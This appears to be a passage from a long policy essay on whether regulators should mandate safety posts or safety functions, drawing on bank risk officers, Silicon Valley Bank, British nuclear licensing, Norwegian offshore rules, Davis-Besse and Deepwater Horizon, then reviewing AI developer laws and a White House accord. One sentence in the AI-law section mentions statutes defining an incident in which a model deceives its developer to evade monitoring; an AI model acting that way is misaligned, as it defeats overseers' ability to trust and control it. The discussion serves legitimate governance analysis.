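In a 2019 working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Lakshmi Balasubramanyan, Naveen Daniel, Joseph Haubrich and Lalitha Naveen compared the change in risk at banks that had to adopt a risk committee or risk officer with the change at banks that already complied. They also compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it, which should be otherwise similar. They found no evidence that either the committee or the officer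 reduced risk.

This result weakens the case for a licence that only requires firms to appoint a risk officer, but it doesn't prove that such mandates are useless. Few banks are close to the $50 billion threshold, so the comparison there relies on a small group. The years after 2010 were fairly calm for American banks, and a risk officer should matter most in a crisis. Regulators also introduced stress tests and stricter capital rules at about the same time, which may have left less for the officer to improve.

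Another explanation is that risk committees were never likely to reduce risk on average. René Stulz, James Tompkins, Rohan Williamson and Zhongxia Ye argue in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021) that a bank earns its profits by taking risks, and that a good committee helps it take the right amount. A committee could therefore raise risk at an overly cautious bank and lower it at a reckless one. They too found that setting up a committee did not lower risk on average. On this view, the mandate may be working as shareholders would like while doing little to protect the people who pay when a bank fails.

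The voluntary and mandatory results are compatible. A bank that wants a strong risk officer gives them status and pay and listens to them, and Ellul and Yerramilli's score reflects all three. A bank that hires one because the law requires it can comply by providing only the title and the reporting line. So the evidence gives some support to the idea that these organisational properties make banks safer, and much less to the idea that the post alone does. It leaves open whether a law can create the properties in a bank that doesn't want them.

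### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology start-ups, had no chief risk officer for about eight months after the previous one stepped down from the role in April 2022. Federal rules required the post because the bank's parent had long had more than $50 billion in assets. American aviation officials would have expected an airline to fill a safety post within about two months.

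Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. It had put a flood of deposits into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March it announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March, when it expected to lose over $100 billion more in deposits, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. Customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money because 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured.

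The vacancy can't have caused the damage, though it may have deprived the bank of its chance to repair it. The bank bought most of the securities in 2020 and 2021, when it had a chief risk officer. An independent review by Starling Advisory Group, whose first findings the Federal Reserve released in September 2026, concluded that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022, a month before the officer stepped down.

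Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had published an earlier review in April 2023. Its main conclusion about the bank was that the board and managers had failed to manage basic risks. Executives' pay depended on short-term profit and the share price and took no account of risk, although the federal rule calls for pay to incorporate risk management. In April 2022, when the bank's own model showed too much exposure to rising interest rates, managers changed an assumption about how long depositors would leave their money. This lowered the measured risk, and the bank kept the securities. The managers at Wittman Pharma had done much the same when they reclassified the discoloured tablets. The bank stopped having a risk officer that same month. A risk officer with authority over the model's assumptions could have objected to the change.

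The board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before. A committee that meets more often counts as stronger in Ellul and Yerramilli's score and would look diligent to an inspector with a checklist, but here the extra meetings were probably a sign of trouble.

Barr's review also found that supervisors were slow to see how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and that they didn't make the bank fix problems quickly enough once they found them. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Barr partly blamed the looser rules that followed a 2018 law and pressure on supervisors to be less assertive.

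The Starling review rejects that explanation. It blames confusion about who had authority to decide and a "culture of risk aversion", in which staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain they were right. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren said the new review appeared to "rewrite history", and that she had already questioned the choice of Starling because of its links to Randal Quarles, the official responsible for supervision when the rules were loosened. The Federal Reserve had not yet released the full review, so outsiders couldn't check its reasoning. Both reviews agree that supervisors were too slow to act on what they knew. Their disagreement about the cause matters a great deal for banking policy but less for whether a bank should have a risk officer.

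To repair its own organisation, the Federal Reserve has given examiners a monthly report that takes their unresolved concerns directly to senior officials. Bowman also plans to divide supervision into five regions, each with a named leader accountable for all supervision there. She said the existing committees had become "a source for plausible deniability", according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. Britain's parliamentary commission made almost the same criticism of banks in 2013.

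### From lost money to other kinds of harm

In banks, as in other hazardous firms, safety staff are weak because profit is easier to see than risk and outsiders bear some of the damage. The findings about pay, status and vacancies should therefore apply reasonably well to a drug company or an AI developer, at least as warnings about what to look for.

The size of any benefit in banking is not a reliable guide to its size in AI development. A bank's risk officer works with dollar limits and decades of data on loan defaults, and can cut an exposure by, say, a tenth. An AI developer's safety officer has test results whose relation to real harm is uncertain, and often faces a single decision to release or not. Silicon Valley Bank failed because of rising interest rates, perhaps the best-understood risk in banking, whereas an AI safety officer may have the harder job of recognising a danger that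 nobody has seen before.

Incentives may also be worse outside banking. Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders stood to lose their whole investment if it failed, and its managers still took the risk. A developer whose product injures strangers may survive the lawsuits, so its owners have less reason to hire a strong safety officer voluntarily. That strengthens the case for some mandate, though the Dodd-Frank evidence casts doubt on whether the post alone is enough.

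When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the government guaranteed all its deposits over a weekend, and depositors got their money back. A regulator can reasonably rely on learning from failures if it can compensate most of the victims. It has no such remedy for deaths, or for a dangerous model that anyone can already download, so it would have to judge whether a safety officer was effective before the first serious failure, without any losses to use as evidence.

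## Whether a regulator can check a function without fixing the structure

A regulator that requires a function has to judge, before anything goes wrong, whether the firm really performs it. British nuclear inspectors and Norwegian offshore inspectors try to do this at firms that design their own organisations. American inspectors failed to do it at a reactor in Ohio in 2002 and at an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010.

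### Why Britain began to control reorganisations

British nuclear operators were under pressure in the 1990s to cut staff and remove layers of management. In 1998 government inspectors audited Dounreay, an old reactor site in the north of Scotland. They found that four years of reorganisation had left the site with fewer experienced staff, more work done by contractors and unclear responsibility for safety, according to Business Insurance's *Dounreay safety deficient* (1998). The Independent's *Chronic safety faults at Dounreay* reports that they also found that morale was low and senior managers did not regularly walk around the plant.

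In August 1999 the regulator added condition 36, on organisational capability, to every site licence. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the condition was meant to help the regulator control organisational changes. That year the regulator also audited British Energy, which ran eight nuclear power stations. According to the magazine's *The strategy of closure*, the regulator made 103 recommendations for keeping the company capable of meeting its responsibilities as a licensee. The findings came out in January 2000, too late to have prompted the new condition.

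### The nuclear baseline

Condition 36 requires adequate staff and money as well as control over reorganisations. To show that it has enough of the right people, each operator draws up a "nuclear baseline", a record of the posts, numbers and competences that nuclear safety depends on. The Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), an industry guide, treats the baseline as a large part of the "safety case for the organisation". An operator builds it roughly as follows:

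1. It lists every activity that could affect nuclear safety, including work at headquarters and work by contractors.
2. It identifies the roles involved, down to the level where the work no longer affects safety. A control-room operator counts, even one who supervises nobody.
3. It decides how many people each role needs and what they must be able to do, allowing for leave, training and sickness.
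4. It compares those numbers with the people in post and plans how to fill any gaps.
5. It looks for weak points, such as a task that only one person can do or a group of experts who will all retire soon.
6. It tracks signs of strain, such as maintenance backlogs and excessive hours.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) allows one person to hold several roles, but says nobody should run an activity and oversee it at the same time. It also asks for a formal risk assessment of any absence longer than four weeks. Silicon Valley Bank went eight months without a risk officer, which would have required such an assessment at a nuclear site.

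ONR does not expect a detailed analysis of every task, which would be impractical, so it relies heavily on indicators such as backlogs. An established site can cite its good record as evidence that it has enough staff. This is the weakest part of the method, because an understaffed site can run for years before a situation arises that requires more people.

A baseline can be as detailed as the organisation charts that American utilities removed from their reactor licences. But the operator writes the baseline and can change it without amending the licence, as long as it assesses the change first.

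### How an operator grades a reorganisation

Operators usually sort organisational changes into four categories by the harm each change could do if planned or carried out badly, before counting any safeguards. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) gives examples for each category and sets out what the operator should do.

| Category | Typical change | Before the change starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A merger, or large-scale outsourcing of an important safety function | The operator submits its case and waits for ONR's agreement |
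| 2 | A significant cut to a safety team, or new shift patterns | The operator gives at least 20 working days' notice, and waits for agreement if ONR decides to review the change |
| 3 | A small cut to a team, or a transfer of duties between departments | The operator assesses the change and enters it in a register that ONR can sample |
| 4 | Staff leaving when a project ends | The operator enters the change in the register |

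ONR can also call in changes from the lower categories. Its right to agree to a change comes from the operator's own written arrangements and has no formal legal basis. ONR does have a legal power to halt a reorganisation, but expects to use it rarely.

### Cutting a safety team from ten to seven

Suppose a site has ten engineers who independently review proposed changes to the plant. They do 120 reviews a year at 100 hours each, or 12,000 hours in total. Each engineer is paid for 1,800 hours a year and is available for 70% of them, or 1,260, so the work needs 9.5 people. The company wants to cut the team to seven, who could supply 8,820 hours and complete 88 reviews. The director proposing the cut says new software will reduce each review to 70 hours, in which case seven people would be enough.

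The director can't use the software to argue for a lower category, because the grading doesn't account for safeguards. Losing three of ten reviewers is a significant cut to a safety team, so it belongs in category 2. If the director proposed removing them one at a time, each proposal might pass as category 3 and avoid the notice period. ONR calls this "salami slicing" and tells inspectors to look for it in the register.

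The company then has to assess the risks, normally after consulting the engineers, who may point out that one of the three due to leave is the only person who understands the ventilation system. A sensible plan would test the software on 20 reviews before anyone left, remove one post at a time, check the backlog and overtime after each departure, and keep the cut reversible. A senior manager who understands the implications has to endorse the plan, and the site's nuclear safety committee may advise on it.

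ONR receives the proposal at least 20 working days before the start date. If the cut is part of a redundancy programme, ONR expects to hear about it earlier, before the legal consultation with staff begins. It can let the change go ahead or call it in, in which case the company must wait. ONR's specialists would probably want the results of the software trial. If ONR came to doubt the plan after the first engineer had left, it could still order the company to stop.

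A licence that required ten reviewers would have blocked the cut with much less work, but it would have done so even if the software performed as promised. It would also have permitted ten reviewers if the number of reviews rose to 160, when thirteen would be needed.

### What condition 36 can miss

The operator grades its own changes, so an inspector who reads only the notices sees just the changes the operator chose to report. Sampling the register helps, but it can't reveal changes that nobody recorded.

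Replacing one person with another who has the same qualifications does not normally count as an organisational change. Suppose the head of the review team has held up three projects in a year, and the company appoints an equally qualified replacement who never objects to anything. The baseline would look the same afterwards. ONR warns that removing the head of safety from the board or executive can deprive directors of independent advice. The process should therefore catch a loss of status, but it is much less likely to catch the appointment of a more compliant successor.

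Inspectors therefore have to look beyond the baseline. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells them to confirm that people can realistically do their jobs, because "the mere occupation of posts is not sufficient". In November 2024 it returned to Dounreay during a reorganisation called "Fit For the Future". According to ONR's *Dounreay inspection ID 53382* (2024), the team, which included a leadership specialist, went to see how the change was affecting safety and what the site was doing about its culture. This visit came soon after the programme began, whereas inspectors in 1998 had described the damage after four years of changes. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare in Britain for anyone to tell whether this kind of inspection has prevented any.

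### Norway's functional rules

Norway applies the functional approach across its offshore petroleum industry. In 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed oil workers, capsized and killed 123 people. Over the following years the government replaced many detailed rules with functional ones and made companies responsible for checking their own compliance. The regulator, known since 2024 as the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, does not approve a company's management system, but companies need its consent for certain steps, such as drilling an exploration well or starting up a platform.

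The rules require a company to have a management system, set safety objectives, analyse the risk of a major accident before making decisions that affect that risk, and maintain barriers against such accidents. The company must also set its own minimum staffing and competence requirements for any function in which a mistake could have serious consequences. An operator must have an organisation in Norway that can ensure compliance on its own. The company decides its own departments and most of its reporting lines.

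The rules come with non-binding guidelines that refer to recognised standards, many of them written by the Norwegian industry. A company that follows a recommended standard can normally assume that it complies with the rules. If it prefers another solution, it must document that the solution meets the requirement. This approach works best for equipment, because engineers can agree on a standard for a fire pump much more easily than on one for a manager's willingness to hear bad news.

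Norwegian law does prescribe one important post, the safety representative. Employees elect these representatives, who can halt work that puts life or health in immediate danger and are not liable for what the stoppage costs the company. Because managers don't choose them, the regulator has a source inside the company that does not depend on management. The regulator also surveys offshore workers every two years and combines their answers with data on incidents and on tests of safety equipment.

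### Finding problems without getting them fixed

Norway's regulator has been better at diagnosing weak management than at changing it. In November 2004 gas escaped from a well beneath Snorre A, a platform run by Statoil, the state-controlled oil company. Nobody died, but the regulator found 28 breaches of its rules and failures at several levels of the organisation. In 2010 Statoil nearly lost control of another well, at its Gullfaks C platform, and the regulator again found serious faults in how the company had planned the work and assessed the risk.

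In 2019, the Office of the Auditor General of Norway found that the country's offshore safety regulator often failed to check whether companies had corrected the problems its inspections identified, and that it was slow to use its stronger powers. One case was Goliat, a platform in the Barents Sea, which the regulator had allowed to start production in 2016 with unresolved safety problems. The regulator said it would follow up more closely.

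The auditors mostly criticised enforcement, so their criticism gives little support to prescribing structure. A regulator that takes a company's word that it has corrected a procedure would probably do the same for a reporting line. A functional regime does make it more tempting to take the company's word, because inspectors depend on long conversations with the company and may not want to jeopardise them. The remedy is for the regulator to set a deadline for each correction and send an inspector to confirm it was made.

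### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water.

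An inspector with a checklist of review bodies would have found them all in place: a review board on site, a second at company level, and a quality assurance department with a legal right to independence. None of them stopped the corrosion, although there had been signs of it for years. Workers had found boric acid on the lid during several refuelling shutdowns. Filters in the reactor building that normally lasted about a month were clogging with rust and boric acid within days. Engineers had proposed cutting openings to make the lid easier to inspect and clean, but managers had put the work off for more than a decade. After the shutdown in 2000, quality assurance auditors praised the engineers' persistence in cleaning the lid, although the engineers had left deposits on it.

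The NRC missed the problem too, though it had its own inspectors at the plant and rated the plant's performance highly. In late 2001 it was worried about cracked nozzles at reactors of this type and wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of December, but it then accepted a date in February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the company's costs had strongly influenced that decision.

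The best evidence was in the maintenance records. An inspector who asked why the filters needed changing so often, and kept asking until somebody could explain the rust, might have found the leak. This is easier to see in hindsight, because a reactor produces thousands of problem reports a year and most lead nowhere. But the case suggests that an inspector should start with maintenance work that nobody has explained and ask what the review board did about it, because the board's minutes cover only what somebody brought to the board.

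The NRC had long been reluctant to judge how companies managed their plants. In 2004 the General Accounting Office criticised it for having no good way to spot a declining safety culture, and in 2006 the NRC added questions about safety culture to its inspections.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, also leased the seabed and collected the government's oil revenue. It had 55 inspectors in the Gulf for about 3,000 production facilities. Inspectors worked from a list of possible violations that mostly concerned equipment, and they had found no violations when they visited the rig on 1 April.

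The most important failures were in how people made decisions. During the final week, BP kept revising its plan for closing the well, and the regulator approved one revision on the day it arrived. The crew then misread a pressure test that indicated the cement had not sealed the well. No federal rule required that test or explained how to interpret it.

BP had also just reorganised so that its drilling engineers no longer reported to the managers who ran the wells, a separation similar to the one the Columbia investigators wanted at NASA. Three days before the blowout, the manager responsible for the rig's operations wrote to his boss that, with engineering and operations separated, he no longer knew what he could and couldn't decide. The new reporting line may have been a good idea, but BP introduced it during a difficult job without making sure people knew who decided what. An assessment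 like the one condition 36 requires would have covered the transition as well as the final structure, but the American regulator had no comparable power to ask for one.

### The safety management rule that followed

In 2009 the Minerals Management Service proposed requiring offshore operators to adopt four parts of a safety management system, and much of the industry objected. In October 2010 its successor required a full system with 13 parts, including hazard analysis, control of changes, operating procedures and audits. A second rule in 2013 gave everyone on a facility the authority to stop work that posed an imminent danger, and required the operator to identify who had the final say over operations at any moment. It also required accredited outside auditors to lead the audits, which had to take place at least once every three years. Most of these requirements specify functions, but the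 two about authority address confusion that the blowout had exposed.

The operator still chooses and pays its auditors, so an auditor who wants to be hired again in three years has some reason to be lenient, and the regulator gets much of its evidence from the auditor's report. In 2012 a committee of the National Academies warned against reducing the audits to a checklist and recommended that the government combine them with its own inspections, performance indicators and a channel for whistleblowers. Functional rules are supposed to prevent compliance that exists only on paper, but the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, argued in 2016 that the rules in force still required operators to have a programme but not to show that it had reduced risk enough.

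### What inspectors examine

An inspector who checks functions needs several kinds of evidence, because a firm can make any one kind look good. Stoppages by Norwegian safety representatives, the backlogs in a British baseline and the clogged filters at Davis-Besse each help to answer a different question.

| Evidence | What the inspector asks | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Halted work | Who stopped the job, who restarted it, and what changed in between? | A firm with no stoppages may be safe, or its staff may be afraid to stop anything |
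| Overruled objections | Who overruled the objection, and did the written reason answer it? | People who expect to lose stop putting objections in writing |
| Staffing against workload | Do the hours available cover the work, and is the backlog growing? | Staff can clear a backlog by doing each job less carefully |
| Interviews | Do managers and workers describe the same practice? | Managers can coach staff or choose whom the inspector meets |

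British inspectors interview four groups: directors, the person responsible for the condition 36 arrangements, other managers and the workforce. The Office for Nuclear Regulation suggests asking directors whether they would delay a programme if the organisation couldn't cope with it, and asking all four groups how leaders respond when somebody raises a concern. If directors say they welcome concerns but maintenance staff describe a colleague who was moved to night shifts after raising one, the inspector knows what to investigate next. Inspectors could also use the visit to apply some of the tests for independence and authority used on drug companies' quality units.

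### The price of looking

Checking a prescribed post takes much less work than inspecting a function. Suppose one inspector needs half a day to confirm that a qualified person holds the post and reports to the right committee. Inspecting the function might take three people 15 days each, including preparation and the report, or 45 working days in all. For a dozen firms inspected four times a year, checking the post would take 24 working days and inspecting the function would take 2,160, which is about 11 full-time inspectors. At £150,000 each with overheads, those inspectors would cost about £1.6 million a year.

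That is affordable for a dozen large firms, and the regulator could charge them for it, but it would not be affordable everywhere. Inspecting 3,000 facilities once a year in the same way would take 675 inspectors, about twelve times as many as the Minerals Management Service had in the Gulf.

Expertise may be harder to find than money. A review after the blowout found that almost half of the offshore inspectors surveyed did not think they had received enough training. A generalist can read a letter of appointment, but an inspector needs to know reactors to see that rust in a filter may have come from the vessel. ONR deals with this by sending specialists along with the inspector who knows the site, and by training new inspectors on real visits.

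The cheaper check, which only confirms that the safety post is filled, would have passed Davis-Besse. But inspectors carrying out the more expensive check, which judges how well the safety function is performed, also make mistakes. Suppose three of the twelve firms have a weak safety function, and inspectors recognise a weak one 70% of the time but wrongly condemn a sound one 10% of the time. On average they would find 2.1 of the weak firms and condemn 0.9 of the sound ones, so three in ten of their adverse findings would be wrong. If one weak firm in ten leaves its safety post empty, the cheaper check would find an average of only 0.3 of the three weak firms, but it would rarely condemn a sound one.

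The regulator therefore needs to record its evidence for an adverse finding about a function and give the firm a chance to respond. Checks on structure and checks on function can also support each other. If firms must report a vacancy or a cut to a safety team within days, the regulator can use those reports to decide where to send its specialists first, while still visiting firms that report nothing.

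## What AI laws and proposals now require of developers' organisations

The AI laws in force at the end of 2026 mostly require a developer to write its own safety procedures, publish them and follow them. The procedures must cover governance, but the developer decides who does what. The European Union's code of practice specifies more about a company's organisation than any American statute does. A voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has firmer terms on the board than the code or any American statute.

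### Four responsibilities in the European code

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that has used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model it deploys in the EU, unless the regulator grants a waiver, according to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026). The Act's duties are binding, and the code of practice describes one way of meeting them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show compliance by other adequate means, such as comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission could enforce the rules by requesting information, demanding access to models or recalling them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

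Commitment 8 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI is general-purpose AI) deals with the company's organisation. Its first part, Measure 8.1, names four responsibilities for systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model:

- oversight of the company's processes for assessing and reducing the risks
- ownership, which means managing the risks and responding to serious incidents
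- support and monitoring of those processes
- assurance, which means telling the board or another suitable independent body whether the processes are adequate.

These are close to the Three Lines Model, with the board above the lines. A signatory divides them among its board, executives, operational teams and any auditors "as suitable for the Signatories' governance structure and organisational complexity". Up to this point the measure specifies functions (level 2), and it specifies a recipient only for assurance.

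A signatory that doesn't want to argue about whether its own arrangement is good enough can adopt one that the code describes. The measure is "presumed to be fulfilled" if the company does all of the following, as appropriate for the risks:

- gives oversight to a specific board committee or a suitable independent body
- makes the executives who run research or products responsible for the risks that their work creates
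- gives monitoring to at least one other executive, who must not also run research or products
- gives assurance to someone such as a chief audit executive, with an internal audit function or its equivalent in support.

This optional structure is at levels 4 and 5, though the job titles are only examples. Smaller companies can use a simpler version, with one board member in place of the committee. Norway's offshore guidelines work in much the same way. The optional structure gives developers certainty without forbidding other designs. But a company's lawyers will usually recommend the design that comes with a presumption, so most signatories may adopt the same structure.

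The separation in the third item is useful but incomplete, because the risk officer and the head of research could both still report to a chief executive whose bonus depends on releases. Commitment 8 also does not explicitly give the risk officer the power to stop a release.

Measure 8.2 adds resources, which are an organisational property (level 3). The company's management bodies must oversee whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because even a well-staffed safety team can't test much without chips, and the teams building the next product often need the same ones.

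Measure 8.3 calls for a "healthy risk culture" and gives seven examples of indicators. One is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. Another is that the company sets incentives, and gives risk staff enough independence, to encourage unbiased assessment. Supporters of the mixed approach consider independence the most important thing a licence can require, but because it is only one of the seven examples, a signatory could lack it and cite the other six.

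The code also requires a signatory to write a report before putting a model on the market, explaining why the risks are acceptable and how it decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision. The EU's AI Office must receive the report by the day of release, unredacted except where national security law requires. An official could compare the report with the responsibilities the company says it has assigned and, if the risk officer doesn't appear in it, ask why. But the company doesn't need the office's approval to release the model. A company that the office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim one.

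### California makes developers keep their own promises

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its most extensive duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation, each must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. The fourth is how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The ninth is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". Neither item mentions a post, a committee or a reporting line, so both are at level 2.

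The law affects a company's structure more than this wording suggests, because the developer must comply with whatever framework it writes. If a framework lets the head of safety postpone a release, and the chief executive releases a postponed model anyway, the company has broken the law, even though the law never required it to have a head of safety. If another developer promises in its framework only that senior leaders will review safety before each release, it could abolish the post of head of safety without breaking or amending the framework.

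California's approach therefore puts the weakest constraints on developers that promise little, a weakness that Coglianese and Lazer expected of mandatory planning. The risk of public embarrassment offers some protection, since anyone can compare the published frameworks and see which are vague.

The law includes a weak form of change control. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody outside the company can object beforehand, and a reorganisation triggers the requirement only if it changes the framework.

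The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion earns that in about ten minutes, so a fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major release. Several violations at once could cost the company much more, as could a public finding that it misled people about its safety work. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a large developer is following its framework.

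The most specific organisational requirement in SB 53 concerns employees who report problems. Kodama and Chen explain that a large developer must provide a reasonable process through which risk staff can report concerns anonymously and reach the company's leaders. The developer must also give anyone who uses the process monthly updates on the investigation. The law specifies some properties of this channel but not who runs it, which puts the requirement at level 3.

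California also bars retaliation against staff who assess or manage risks if they report information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. A report to their own supervisor counts. Suppose a reviewer tells her manager that a model is going out before the safety tests are finished. She may be unable to point to a specific danger without the test results. She would still be protected if her employer had chosen to promise those tests in its framework, because skipping them would then breach the law.

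### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended Act as using the same template as California's law. The bill text from the New York State Senate repeats California's definition of a safety incident in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. New York requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, but it lacks California's whistleblower protections.

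Large developers in New York must also identify responsible contacts, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Officials can direct questions to these contacts, but the contacts are not accountable in the way that a British bank's senior managers are.

Illinois's SB 315 passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. LegiScan and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) say it takes effect on 1 January 2027, except for the audits, which start a year later. Cooley gives 2028 for the whole law. A covered developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. This requirement is at least as close in form to a licence as New York's registration, but DLA Piper mentions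 no power for officials to reject a statement because the developer seems unsafe.

From 1 January 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report on whether the developer has complied with the law's framework requirements, recommend improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. No other American AI statute requires an independent auditor to examine whether safety staff have any power.

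The clause doesn't define empowerment, and according to DLA Piper the law doesn't define internal controls either. One auditor might call the head of safety empowered because the job description says they "may recommend" a delay. Another might check how many of the head of safety's recommended delays the company accepted. Both would have covered the subject. The second auditor would probably criticise a developer that had given nobody real authority, but whether the developer had broken the law would depend largely on its own framework.

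The developer also sends the state a redacted version of the audit report, from which it may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper found no explicit right for any state body to see the full report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that. A developer might redact a passage on how the chief executive overruled the safety team because it is hard to separate from details of an unreleased product. Britain's nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can interview the people involved.

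### Four layers at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court.

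The one-page AI accord released by the White House sets out four layers of controls and audits. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording.

The first layer is "robust internal controls" that monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and prevent the models from hacking other systems. This is a function (level 2) because a company can assign the work to anyone.

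For the second layer, each company must "empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls work and that any problems are fixed. The accord does not require a particular department, head or reporting line. Because the team must be empowered, this is a level 3 requirement, a function with a property, though the property is vague. Combining the two duties is also a flaw, because a team that has to get a fault repaired may later have to judge whether its own repair was good enough.

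The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work as intended. This layer too is defined by a function, assessment, and a property, independence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method, so each company can choose both. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might narrow that choice.

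The fourth layer is a prescribed structure (level 5). Each company must designate "an independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the controls. The committee receives reports from the teams that operate the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and must make sure problems are fixed. Auditors can therefore report to the board without relying on the chief executive to pass on their findings. The accord has no rules on who appoints the auditors, who sets the internal team's pay or who may dismiss its head. A person who controls most of a company's votes may also be able to replace the committee's members.

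Meta signed the accord, which requires a board committee, but declined to sign the European code, which treats a committee as only one way to comply. The European Commission can act against a company that fails to meet its duties, whereas breaking the accord has no legal penalty. This suggests that companies may accept much more prescriptive rules when nobody can enforce them.

People who want stricter rules and people who want fewer can both criticise the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also described the accord as voluntary. The complaint about weak enforcement is fair, but the accord requires outsiders to check the company's work, so a company that kept its word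 would not be policing itself entirely.

People who distrust regulation have a different reason to worry, because the accord could lead to more of it. The Western Journal presented the accord as an attempt to avoid "the heavy hand of regulation", but the signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A board committee that six large companies can easily afford might then become compulsory for a start-up with three directors. Someone who prefers functional requirements could accept the first three layers and still object to making the committee compulsory.

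### Bills that would license the auditors

Two federal proposals would license the organisations that check developers, but not the developers themselves. According to DLA Piper, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft by two legislators, would require the government to license and oversee "independent verification organizations". Large developers would hire these organisations to perform audits. Virginia has also passed a law, SB 384, that directs state officials to study the idea.

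The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has two tiers. A large developer has earned more than $50 million over the past 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion respectively. Because the bill counts spending, a start-up that had spent $2 billion on models while earning $100 million a year would count as large, even though it would fall below California's revenue threshold.

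The bill would require large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, much as California does, and the framework would have to cover "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of such framework". This wording is again at level 2. But the bill would also have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for every item in the framework, including this one, and review them at least once a year. The Under Secretary could therefore choose how detailed the governance requirement is, and could require a safety reviewer with a protected budget (level 3) or a chief safety officer who reports to the board (level 5).

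The bill separates checks on compliance from checks on adequacy, which Illinois largely combines. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. For very large developers, a licensed verification organisation would also assess whether the framework, governance and safeguards were adequate. The American meat inspectors could check compliance with a plan but not its quality.

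A verification organisation would need to show that it was independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding, submit a plan of its methods and list its staff's technical qualifications. The government would revoke its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. In the second case, it could keep the licence if it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

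That last rule gives the verifier a stronger reason to be strict than offshore oil auditors have, but it could also make the verifier too cautious. A verifier that reported 200 possible weaknesses would be harder to blame than one that reported only the five it thought serious, but the developer's board would then have to work out which of the 200 were serious.

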